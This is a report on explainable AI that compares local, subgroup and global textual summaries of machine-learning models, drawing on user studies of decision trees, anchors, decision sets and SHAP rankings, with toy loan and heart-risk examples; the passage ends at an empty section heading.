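# Local and global textual summaries of a model: how scope affects what readers understand

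## What a textual summary says about a model, and how understanding is tested

In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A bank's loan model, for example, takes facts about an applicant and returns "approve" or "reject". Engineers usually fit the rule to past data with a training program instead of writing it by hand, and the result may combine hundreds of numbers in a way that nobody can follow by looking at them. A textual summary describes the rule in words for readers who use the model, check it or are affected by its decisions.

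Textual summaries are one product of explainable AI, a field that also produces charts, tables of weights and highlighted images. Much of what researchers know about readers comes from those other forms, and a finding about heatmaps may not apply to prose.

A toy loan model illustrates the terms. It uses three features, or pieces of input: the applicant's debts as a share of yearly income, the number of missed payments in the past two years, and whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed. The model rejects anyone with two or more missed payments. Of the rest, it approves salaried applicants with debts below 40 per cent of income and self-employed applicants with debts below 25 per cent. It rejects Ms Ortega, who is salaried, has missed one payment and has debts at 46 per cent of her income.

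### Scope

The scope of a summary is the range of cases it is about.

- A local summary explains one prediction: "The model rejected Ms Ortega's application because her debts come to 46 per cent of her income, and the limit is 40 per cent."
- A subgroup summary describes how the model behaves on a stated group of cases: "Among self-employed applicants, the model approves those with debts below 25 per cent of income and at most one missed payment."
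- A global summary describes how the model behaves over all its cases: "Approval depends mainly on how large an applicant's debts are relative to income."

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) draws the same three-way distinction but calls the middle scope "cohort". Members of the group need not share an input such as employment status. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) gives a model's false positives as an example of a group that an explanation might address. For a loan model, those would be the applicants it approved who then failed to repay.

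Scope and length are separate choices. The global summary above is one sentence long and names one feature out of three. A local summary could fill a page and still be only about Ms Ortega's case. It could give her standing on each feature, compare her with applicants who only just passed, and list every change that would have turned the rejection into an approval. If a study compares a short local text with a long global one, either scope or length could account for a difference in what readers understood.

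### Completeness and soundness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic to describe how an explanation can fall short. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the text describes ("the whole truth"), and soundness is how accurate that description is ("nothing but the truth"). A designer can vary the two independently. Leaving out part of the reasoning reduces completeness, while replacing the real rule with a simpler one reduces soundness. The researchers deliberately made such replacements in their study of a music recommender, which used paper sheets of diagrams and feature lists as explanations. The recommender combined 100 decision trees (branching sets of conditions) to pick each song, but the least sound version of the sheets explained the choice by a single feature.

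In practice, shortening a text often weakens one of the two to preserve the other. The sentence "The model approves everyone with debts below 25 per cent of income" is unsound, since the model rejects an applicant with low debts and three missed payments. Adding "usually" makes the sentence true if few applicants have missed payments, but readers then cannot tell which cases are the exceptions.

Scope also limits how complete a summary can be. A local summary can set out every step that led to Ms Ortega's rejection and still describe very little of the model's behaviour. A global summary can cover much more, but may fall far short of what its scope allows. It also does not necessarily include the information a local summary would give. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan officer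 who must judge whether a model used gender in one decision. A statement that the model rarely uses gender does not help that officer, even if it is true.

The terminology in the literature is not settled. Sokol and Flach use "completeness" for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it, and suggest measuring it by the share of cases to which the explanation applies. That share is better called coverage, because a rule can apply to nine applicants in ten and describe little of what the model does with them. The meaning of "fidelity" also varies. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) uses it as an umbrella term for soundness and completeness, while in the narrower sense it is the share of cases in which the output implied by the summary matches the model's output.

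### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that a text makes on the reader's attention and working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. To apply even the toy model's full rule, a reader has to keep in mind two debt limits, one payment limit and the fact that missed payments override low debts. Real models have many more features. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, warns that a score for every word of an input can overwhelm end users, and that the load grows with the length of the input. It suggests describing a few concepts instead.

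Word counts are only a rough guide to load, because people group information into cognitive chunks, each of which they hold as one item. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat chunks as the basic units of an explanation. A chunk may be a raw feature or a derived concept that already means something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. If "over-indebted" means having debts of at least 40 per cent of income, or at least 25 per cent for the self-employed, the toy model's whole rule fits on one line: it rejects over-indebted applicants and applicants with two or more missed payments. A loan officer who already uses the word in that sense has very little to take in. A newcomer has to learn the definition first, and may find the one line no easier than the longer version. Even a well-chosen concept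 may not help. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites work on logic programs in which recognisable intermediate concepts only sometimes shortened the time people needed.

Researchers measure cognitive load by reading or response time, errors, and questionnaires, but each of these can also reflect other things. A long reading time may mean that the text is hard or that it is interesting, and a reader who gives up after one paragraph has a short reading time. Errors may come from overload or from a text that lacks the answer.

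The usual questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, on which people rate the mental workload of a task. Kulesza and colleagues used three of its questions, on mental demand, effort and frustration, each with a 21-point scale, and added up the answers to measure the burden of attending to an explanation. Such ratings measure how hard the reading felt, not what the reader learned, and the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) accordingly counts them as only indirect evidence of understanding. Readers may learn a lot from a demanding text and nothing from an easy one. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* makes this point about descriptions of training data, where people preferred short versions because they felt comfortable. In the same study, readers who could open the detail step by step reported about as much load as readers of the short versions, so more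 detail does not necessarily mean more load.

### Tests of understanding

The easiest way to test understanding is to ask readers how well they think they understand the model, which measures their perceived understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used five items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a popular instrument that they note lacks psychometric validation. Ratings measure whether readers feel informed, which matters because people who see no benefit in an explanation may stop reading it. But they don't measure whether readers are right, and a fluent but false summary could earn high ratings. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested feature scores, rules and example-based explanations, and found no sign that users' ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them.

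A harder test is to ask readers to name the features the model uses, or to state its rule. Kulesza and colleagues counted each participant's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Without the subtraction, a person could score well by listing every feature they could think of. This test reveals false beliefs that a rating would miss, such as the idea that the recommender used the singer's tone of voice. But someone may correctly name debts, missed payments and employment status without knowing the rule that missed payments override the rest, or may just be repeating words from the summary. Scoring free answers also takes judgement. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their study could earn credit for a passing mention of "peaks" without understanding much.

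In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the target is the model's output, whether or not it is correct. For a loan model, the reader predicts whether the model would approve the applicant, not whether the applicant would repay. The test comes closer than a list of features to what people need from a summary, but it is easy to run badly. A local summary usually contains the output, so a reader who has been told that the model rejected Ms Ortega can "predict" her rejection by repeating the summary.

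Hase and Bansal tested participants twice to measure what explanations added. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds estimates the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer, and they required a prediction for every input. A score means little without a baseline like the first round. If a loan model approves 80 per cent of applicants, a person who always answers "approve" scores 80 per cent without reading anything.

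The prediction test still has two weaknesses. Participants could not look at the examples while predicting, so the score reflects memory as well as comprehension. People can also predict well while misunderstanding the model. When Baer and colleagues gave people accurate heatmaps over time series, only 12 of the 23 who predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs correctly could also name the pattern behind them.

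Counterfactual simulation tests whether the reader can predict how the output changes when the input changes. Published versions of the test differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what must change to produce a desired output. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) asks this as a multiple-choice question about a model of student behaviour: "which of the following changes to the input would alter the model's prediction?" Hase and Bansal instead show people the original input, its output and the explanation, then give them an edited input and ask for the new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies this last version to explanations of language models, and this report uses the term in the same sense.

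Prose explanations pose an extra difficulty because they don't cover many of the possible changes to an input. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators judge whether the explanation logically implies an output for the edited input, and the score excludes edits for which it implies none. Precision is the share of the remaining edits on which the annotator's answer matches the model's. This is a sensible way to reduce guesswork, but it means that precision measures only something like soundness. For example, an explanation that implies an output for two edits out of ten, and is right about both, has a precision of 100 per cent.

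The toy model shows how a reader can pass one test of understanding and fail another. The table shows the answers a reader could give from the local summary of Ms Ortega's case, the one-sentence global summary, and the full rule.

| Question for the reader | Local summary | One-sentence global summary | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features does the model use? | One of three | One of three | All three |
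| Forward: a new salaried applicant has debts at 30 per cent of income and three missed payments. What is the output? | "Approve" (wrong) | A guess | "Reject" (right) |
| Counterfactual: Ms Ortega's debts fall to 35 per cent. What is the output? | "Approve" (right) | A guess | "Approve" (right, after checking all three features) |

The local summary does well on the counterfactual question because the edit changes the one feature the summary mentions. If the edit had also made Ms Ortega self-employed, the model would have rejected her again, and a reader who trusted the 40 per cent limit would have predicted the wrong outcome. An experimenter's choice of edits can therefore favour one scope over the other, because local summaries suit questions close to the explained case, while global summaries suit questions about unfamiliar cases if they are detailed enough to imply an answer.

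The questions that matter depend on the reader. Calderon and Reichart expect a physician to want an explanation of the prediction for one patient, and a scientist to want the broader pattern. Nofshin and colleagues contrast a rejected applicant, who may want only the most influential factors, with a compliance employee, who may need every detail to catch a small breach. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone making a decision at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while someone auditing a model for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

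The full rule gives the right answer in every row of the table, but the toy model has only three features and its rule takes two sentences. A comparable text for a model with fifty features would run to pages, and a reader who lost track halfway through might predict no better than someone who had read a single sentence. A global summary can give the reader more information about the model, but whether it is worth the extra effort depends on how much of that information people absorb.

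## How the text is produced at each scope, and what it leaves out

A decision tree is easy to put into words because it already consists of simple questions. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, fitted such trees to patient records to predict who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. They wrote a program that turns a tree into a local or global text, and later tested the texts on readers.

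### Two texts from one tree

Their worked example is a patient called Mr Bender. Four questions lead to his prediction:

1. Is he a heavy smoker? No.
2. Is his cholesterol high? No.
3. Is his body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) healthy? No.
4. Does he drink more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day? Yes, so the tree predicts a high risk.

Other patients take other paths through the tree. It predicts high risk for a heavy smoker after the first question, and for anyone else with high cholesterol after the second. For patients with a healthy BMI, the last question is about HDL cholesterol instead of alcohol. Four of the tree's six end points, or leaves, predict high risk, and the other two predict low risk.

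The local text strings together the four answers on Mr Bender's path. Lightly reworded, it runs:

> Mr Bender has a high risk of heart disease because his BMI is not healthy and he drinks over 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even if he is not a heavy smoker and does not have high cholesterol.

The program builds the global text in five steps:

1. Keep the paths that end in a high-risk leaf and drop the others.
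2. Sort them by the statistical confidence of the leaf, and add a word for how common the leaf is.
3. Within each path, move the conditions that seem to contradict a high risk, such as a healthy BMI, to the end and put "even if" before them.
4. Join the conditions with "and".
5. Add a header with the age and sex of the patients.

For the Bender tree, the result is a list of four rules (again reworded, and without the header and the frequency words, which the published example also lacks):

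> A patient has a high risk if:
>
> 1. the patient is a heavy smoker;
> 2. cholesterol is high, even if the patient is not a heavy smoker;
> 3. HDL cholesterol is high, even if the patient is not a heavy smoker, cholesterol is not high and BMI is healthy;
> 4. BMI is not healthy and the patient drinks over 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even if the patient is not a heavy smoker and cholesterol is not high.
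>
> Mr Bender has a high risk because he meets rule 4.

The global text contains 11 conditions on five features, compared with four conditions on four features in the local text. The global text is also partly local, because its last line identifies the rule that decided this patient's case.

Much of the extra length is avoidable. If a patient has an unhealthy BMI and drinks more than 124.5 ml a day, the tree predicts a high risk whatever the answers on smoking and cholesterol, because a "yes" to either of those questions also leads to a high-risk leaf. So two conditions would have been enough to explain Mr Bender's prediction. *No silver bullet* gives a similar example with an ordered list of rules, in which two of the applicable rule's five conditions already guarantee the output. Removing the redundant conditions from the Bender rules leaves six conditions: heavy smoking; high cholesterol;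 a healthy BMI with high HDL cholesterol; an unhealthy BMI with heavy drinking. This shorter text matches the tree's output for every patient. The original text follows the order of the tree's questions, which readers don't need to know.

The phrase "even if" is accurate in rule 4, where the conditions after it make no difference, but partly wrong in rule 3. A patient with high HDL cholesterol gets a high-risk prediction only if BMI is healthy (or if another rule applies). If BMI is unhealthy, the tree ignores HDL and uses alcohol instead. A reader who takes "even if BMI is healthy" literally will conclude that high HDL is enough by itself, and may expect an unhealthy BMI to raise the risk further. The program moved the condition after "even if" because a healthy BMI is surprising in a high-risk rule, although rule 3 requires it.

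The local text has a different gap, which matters if Mr Bender wants to know what would lower his predicted risk. Cutting his drinking below the limit would lower it, because he would then land in a low-risk leaf. Reaching a healthy BMI might not, because the prediction would then depend on his HDL cholesterol, which the local text never mentions. The text nevertheless presents BMI and alcohol as the same kind of reason. Someone with the global text could work out the difference from rule 3, unless the words "even if" misled them.

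The global text omits both low-risk paths, but readers can still use it to classify every patient. Each patient ends up in exactly one leaf, and the four rules describe all the high-risk leaves, so anyone who meets none of the rules is low-risk. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification*, use the same convention in models that classify a case as positive if it meets at least one rule. The convention saves space, but it works only if there are two possible outputs and the reader knows that the list is complete. The heading "A patient has a high risk if" leaves open the possibility that patients who meet none of the rules are also high-risk. The convention is also less convenient for low-risk patients, who have to check all four rules and get no positive reason for their result.

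### Coverage, precision and fidelity

Precision joins the two measures defined earlier, coverage and fidelity. As formulas:

- coverage = cases that meet the rule's conditions ÷ all cases
- precision = covered cases in which the model's output is the one the rule gives ÷ covered cases
- fidelity = cases in which the output implied by the text matches the model's output ÷ all cases

Sivaprasad and colleagues do not report how many patients fall in each leaf of the Bender tree, so the figures in this table are invented, with 100 imaginary patients divided among the six leaves.

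| Path through the tree | Output | Patients | Of these, drink over 124.5 ml | Of these, drink over 124.5 ml and have an unhealthy BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoker | High | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Not a heavy smoker, high cholesterol | High | 35 | 9 | 6 |
| Neither, healthy BMI, high HDL | High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither, healthy BMI, HDL not high | Low | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither, unhealthy BMI, over 124.5 ml | High | 5 | 5 | 5 |
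| Neither, unhealthy BMI, 124.5 ml or less | Low | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 high, 39 low | 100 | 26 | 15 |

Mr Bender's four-condition text, read as a rule, covers 5 patients out of 100. The model predicts high risk for all five, so the rule's coverage is 5 per cent and its precision is 100 per cent. The two-condition version covers 15 patients, three times as many, and its precision is still 100 per cent because, in this case, the deleted conditions only narrowed the rule.

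A rule's precision should be compared with a baseline. If 33 of the 50 patients in the first two rows have an unhealthy BMI, the rule "patients with an unhealthy BMI have a high risk" would cover 63 patients, 38 of whom get a high-risk prediction. Its precision would be 60 per cent, but 61 per cent of all patients get that prediction, so the rule would be slightly less precise than predicting high risk for everyone. BMI still matters in this tree because it determines whether HDL or alcohol decides the case, but a one-condition rule cannot express that.

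For a global text, fidelity is usually the more useful measure, but it depends on what readers assume about cases the text does not mention. For example, suppose 9 of the 15 heavy smokers have high cholesterol. The sentence "Patients with high cholesterol have a high risk" then covers 44 patients and is right about all of them. If readers conclude that everyone else has a low risk, they will also be right about the 39 low-risk patients but wrong about the other 17, so the fidelity is 83 per cent. If they conclude nothing about the rest, the text implies an output for only 44 patients, and its fidelity is 44 per cent.

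The full list of four rules has a fidelity of 100 per cent when read correctly. If 10 of the 25 patients in the last leaf have high HDL, a reader misled by "even if" in rule 3 will wrongly expect a high-risk prediction for those 10, and the fidelity of the text as that reader understands it will fall to 90 per cent.

None of these measures shows whether the model is right about the patients. The tree that Sivaprasad and colleagues fitted to their whole dataset classified about 85 per cent of the held-out patients correctly. A text with perfect fidelity to that tree would reproduce its mistakes about the other 15 per cent.

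### Local rules with a stated range

A program has to find rules for a neural network by testing it from outside, because the network has no decision paths to read off. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) does this for one prediction at a time. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and under which the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the values of the other features. The paper's examples require a precision of at least 95 per cent. If several rules pass, the program picks the one that applies to the largest share of cases.

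The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to every case, and adds conditions step by step. For Mr Bender, the empty rule has a precision of 61 per cent on the invented figures. Of the four conditions in his local text, drinking over 124.5 ml raises precision the most, to 85 per cent (22 of 26 patients). Adding an unhealthy BMI raises it to 100 per cent, so the search can stop. The anchor is the two-condition version of his text, reported with its coverage of 15 per cent.

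This example assumes a complete table of patients. The real program estimates precision by making up inputs that meet the rule and running the model on them. For a loan model, it might hold the applicant's debts fixed and draw the other facts from other applicants. For a film review, it keeps certain words and replaces the others with words of the same part of speech. The program keeps several candidate rules as it searches, since a condition that looks best at first may lead to a narrow rule later.

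Precision and coverage therefore depend on how the program generates the inputs. To find an anchor for an image classifier that recognised a beagle, the program pasted parts of the dog onto other pictures, and Ribeiro and colleagues call the results "admittedly bizarre". A precision of 95 per cent on such pictures does not guarantee the same precision on ordinary photographs.

Some anchors are short and useful. In a model of loan repayment, for example, one anchor is that a credit score of 649 or below leads to a prediction of a bad loan. Others are close to useless. An income model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Almost any change would have altered the prediction, so there was no broad rule to find. The method has other limits, according to the Alan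 Turing Institute. For example, numerical features must first be divided into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, a method that gives each feature a weight by fitting a simple formula around one case. The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning. They saw explanations of one and then two predictions, and forecast the model's output for new inputs. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". After one explanation of the income model, people who had seen an anchor answered 43 per cent of the questions, all correctly, while people who had seen LIME weights answered 89 per cent and got 68 per cent of those right. Anchor readers were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction against 29 for LIME readers.

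The result supports the main claim for anchors, that people can tell when such a rule applies, but it doesn't show that anchor readers knew more about the model overall. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of the share of all questions that people answered correctly, about 43 per cent for anchors and 61 per cent for LIME. The difference in precision was also inconsistent. It disappeared after a second explanation of the income model (87 per cent for anchors, 90 for LIME). On a model that predicted reoffending, the two methods were level after one explanation, but anchors were far ahead after two.

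A collection of anchors can serve as a global summary. The researchers' program picks anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. In a simulation with the reoffending model, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, while ten well-chosen ones together covered about half. A summary of ten rules therefore still left out the model's behaviour in about half the cases.

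### Models designed to be read

An engineer can train a model that is already a short set of rules, instead of describing a complicated model afterwards. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) do this in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, using if-then rules such as "if the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or older, then lung cancer". The rules have no order, and each can be read by itself. Because the text is the model, its fidelity is 100 per cent as long as it includes what happens when no rule applies or two rules conflict.

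The training program scores each possible set of rules R with a weighted sum of seven terms and looks for the set with the highest score:

score(R) = λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

The weights λ determine how much each term counts. The first two terms reward having few rules and few conditions. The next two penalise overlap, with separate weights for rules that give the same output and rules that give different ones. The fifth rewards having at least one rule for each possible output. The last two reward accuracy by favouring rules that cover few cases of the wrong class and sets that classify many cases correctly. Finding the best set is impractical, so the program searches for a good one. The method is still slow, but Filip and Kliegr, in *PyIDS*, later published an implementation up to several orders of magnitude faster.

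The more readable models predicted less well. On records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, the decision set had 12 rules with 3.2 conditions each, and scored 61.2 on a scale of predictive performance (the area under the ROC curve) where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers removed the two terms that reward brevity, the score rose to 63.6 and the rules became twice as long. A less readable model of 50 combined trees scored 64.2. These differences are small, but none of the models predicted the diseases well.

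The rules also did not cover about 13 per cent of patients, who received a default output, the most common class in the training data. Across the three datasets in the paper, the default or the procedure for settling conflicts decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases. A text that lists only the rules omits those cases or misleads readers about them because, unlike the Bender text, it describes a model with more than two possible outputs.

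Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with decision lists, in which the rules are joined by "else if". Each rule in a list applies only when no earlier rule does. The third rule may read "if BMI is above a certain level and age is at least 60, then diabetes", but the reader has to add "and the conditions of the first two rules are not met". The Bender text states these added conditions, which is why its later rules are longer.

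The researchers gave 47 students on a data-mining course either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the disease records. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote two descriptions of the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
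| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

In their descriptions, students with decision lists often forgot the negations from earlier rules, and some described one disease by the absence of another. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the word "else", because the two texts came from separately trained models with different rules, and the list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. All the participants were also familiar with logical conditions. Both texts were global, so the study compared ways to arrange a global text and didn't test whether a local one would have served the students better.

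*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) adapted decision sets to describe an existing model. The method optimizes the rules for fidelity to that model instead of accuracy on the data. An engineer can therefore keep the more complicated model, but the rules only approximate it, so readers need to know their fidelity to judge how far to rely on them.

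### Feature attributions in words

Many explanation tools give each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction, rather than producing rules, and a program or a person turns the scores into a sentence. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides it among the features. Sivaprasad and colleagues turned SHAP scores into text by listing the features with scores above zero, from highest to lowest. The resulting short list omits everything that lowered the patient's predicted risk. It also contains no thresholds, so a reader can't work out how much less the patient would have to drink.

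The same output can also take several forms. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a model of risk in breast-cancer radiotherapy whose results users saw as raw rules, a radar graph and a list of factors with percentages. A reader who learns that a factor accounts for 30 per cent of a prediction cannot tell from this how the prediction would change if the factor changed, even though the percentage looks precise.

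Local scores also tempt people to generalise. In a film review that contains the word "memorable", a sentiment classifier gave that word a SHAP score of 0.48, the highest in the sentence. It seems natural to conclude that very positive words push the model strongly towards a positive verdict. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, propose writing such a conclusion as a rule that can be checked: words more positive than "memorable" have a score between 0.48 and 1. They then measure the rule's coverage, counted over words instead of cases, and two other things:

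- validity: the share of the covered words whose score falls in the stated range
- sharpness: roughly, one minus the probability that the score of a randomly chosen word falls in the range

The "memorable" rule covers 1.6 per cent of words and has a sharpness of 99.8 per cent, because scores that high are very rare. Its validity is only 3.1 per cent, so it is nearly always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4 per cent and lowers sharpness to 28.6 per cent. The corrected rule is that very positive words rarely count noticeably against a positive verdict, a much weaker claim than the single example suggested. Sharpness usefully supplements coverage and precision, because a vague text can be valid just by excluding so little. High validity still doesn't prove that the summary describes the model correctly, because the test compares the summary with SHAP scores,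 which may misrepresent the model.

Programs usually get a global summary from local scores in a simpler way. They drop the plus and minus signs, average each feature's scores over all cases and rank the features by the result. A writer can then write, for example, "BMI and alcohol are the two most important features". This average loses much of the information in the local scores. The table below illustrates this with three invented models that give a risk score between 0 and 1 from BMI and drinking alone. It assumes that the four kinds of patient are equally common, so each model's average output is 0.5. The SHAP scores for BMI and alcohol are in brackets, in that order.

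| Patient | Model A: both raise the risk | Model B: BMI raises it, alcohol lowers it | Model C: high only if both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy BMI, light drinker | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25, +0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) |
| Unhealthy BMI, light drinker | 0.5 (+0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) |
| Healthy BMI, heavy drinker | 0.5 (−0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) |
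| Unhealthy BMI, heavy drinker | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0.5 (+0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) |
| Mean absolute score | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In model C, neither feature has any effect by itself. Knowing only that a patient has an unhealthy BMI leaves the expected risk at 0.5, which changes only once drinking is also known. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be learned. For the patient in the last row, BMI contributes 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

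All three models produce the same ranking with the same numbers. If a heavy drinker reads that alcohol is important and cuts down, their predicted risk would fall under model A and rise under model B, while under model C the change would depend on BMI. Averaging the signed scores would not help much, because every average in the table would be zero.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) shows that a global ranking can also leave out how a feature's scores vary between people. In a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, capital gains came third in the usual ranking by mean absolute score, with 0.73 against 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20 per cent of people, compared with 34 per cent for hours. A few very large scores had raised the average for capital gains. Capital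 losses came eighth in the usual ranking but second when the researchers ranked features by the difference between their highest and lowest scores.

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed ten developers and data scientists about how they work with explanation tools. All ten used mean absolute rankings in their work. Seven returned for a second interview, in which they studied a model with the usual ranking and then with four rankings side by side, each based on a different statistic. Five of the seven used the disagreements between rankings to find new insights or places to start debugging. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, a nearly impossible reading that pointed to errors in the data.

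Participants became less sure that they understood the model after they saw the extra rankings, and one described being confused about which to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this effect because the first ranking had made participants overconfident, even though they had charts showing the full distribution of scores from the start. The study did not test whether participants' new beliefs about the model were more accurate. It involved only seven experts reading charts, so it is weak evidence about how other people read prose. Participants objected mainly to the time it would take to compare several rankings, and one said it would be easy to skip the others under pressure at work.

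## What a longer summary costs the reader, and what it adds

Every rule in a summary takes time to read but helps only with the cases it covers. A writer deciding whether to add a rule has to weigh the added reading time against that help, and most experiments have measured only one of the two.

### The cost of extra lines and new concepts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured the burden on readers with made-up rules about aliens. Participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out either what each alien likes to eat in different situations or, in a parallel version, which drugs suit each alien's symptoms. They saw the rules for one alien, some facts about its situation and a recommended meal or treatment, and had to decide whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. Because the aliens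 were invented, participants had to rely on what they read. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, as decision sets of the kind Lakkaraju and colleagues train, and did not use a real model.

One set of rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". If the alien was coughing on a weekend, the participant had to work out that it was windy, find the rule that applied, see that it allowed fruit and grains, and look up which foods counted as grains.

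The researchers varied three properties of the rules:

- Size: the list had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the conclusions had up to 2 or 5 terms.
- New concepts: the rules relied on one to five newly defined concepts such as "windy". Some versions gave each concept a name and a line of its own, while others wrote out the definition in every rule that used it.
- Repetition: the facts about the alien came up between one and five times in the rules.

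*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019), a follow-up by largely the same group, added two tasks. In one, participants themselves chose a food or drug that would suit the alien. In the other, the researchers changed one fact about the alien, for example from "hoarse" to "anxious", and asked whether the verdict on the recommendation would change.

The table gives the estimated extra time per question. Each range spans the estimates for the food and medical versions.

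| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, original | Extra seconds, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in the conclusions | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Naming the concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

Most of the estimates for terms and repetitions were too uncertain to remain significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. For the follow-up, Lage and colleagues write that more lines slowed readers significantly only in the food version, but the p-values in their table point to the medical version instead.

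Participants took 26 to 30 seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2 in the original experiment, but only 8 or 9 seconds longer in the follow-up. The follow-up averaged over three tasks, which may partly explain the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to quote a fixed number of seconds per rule. The time added by each new concept was more stable, at roughly five to eight seconds.

Few of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by at most about 1.7 percentage points per extra line. In the medical version, it rose slightly with the number of new concepts, and the researchers wonder whether harder rules made people concentrate. In the follow-up, no change to the rules had a significant effect. The researchers told participants in both experiments to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly made people slower. People in a hurry would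 probably make more mistakes instead. In pilot studies for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the longer technical report on the follow-up, participants under a time limit tended to guess as it ran out, and their accuracy was much lower.

Readers also liked longer lists less. In the original experiment, they rated the rules from 1 to 10, and a 10-line list scored an estimated 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than a 2-line one. In the follow-up, difficulty ratings rose and fell with response times. This may be because people can judge how hard a text is, or because the participants were crowdworkers paid a fixed amount, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay.

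People were faster when the definition was written into each rule, even though this made the rules longer. The researchers had expected named concepts to save time, because a name is shorter than a definition. But with a named concept, the reader has to find the line that defines "windy" and then the rule that uses it. The names in these experiments were also arbitrary, since coughing has nothing to do with wind, and in the follow-up each one appeared only twice in the rules. "Over-indebted" would be a different case for a loan officer who already uses the word, but the experiments didn't test familiar concepts. Their results are still a reason not to invent terms just to make a summary look shorter.

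These effects were measured in unusually capable readers. The follow-up recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues defend this filter by arguing that real users would have some training. But if a summary is meant for loan applicants or patients, the people who failed may be closer to the intended audience.

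The experiments also measured only the drawbacks of length. Every version of the rules contained everything participants needed to answer the question, so a ten-line list had no advantage over a two-line one. In a real summary, the extra lines would cover cases that the shorter text does not.

The participants read the rules as a list. The group had tried paragraphs in its pilots, but a list seemed easier to follow. That finding was informal and concerns people who had to look up an answer in the text. Someone who reads a summary once to get a general idea of a model may prefer paragraphs.

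### How people work through rules and weights

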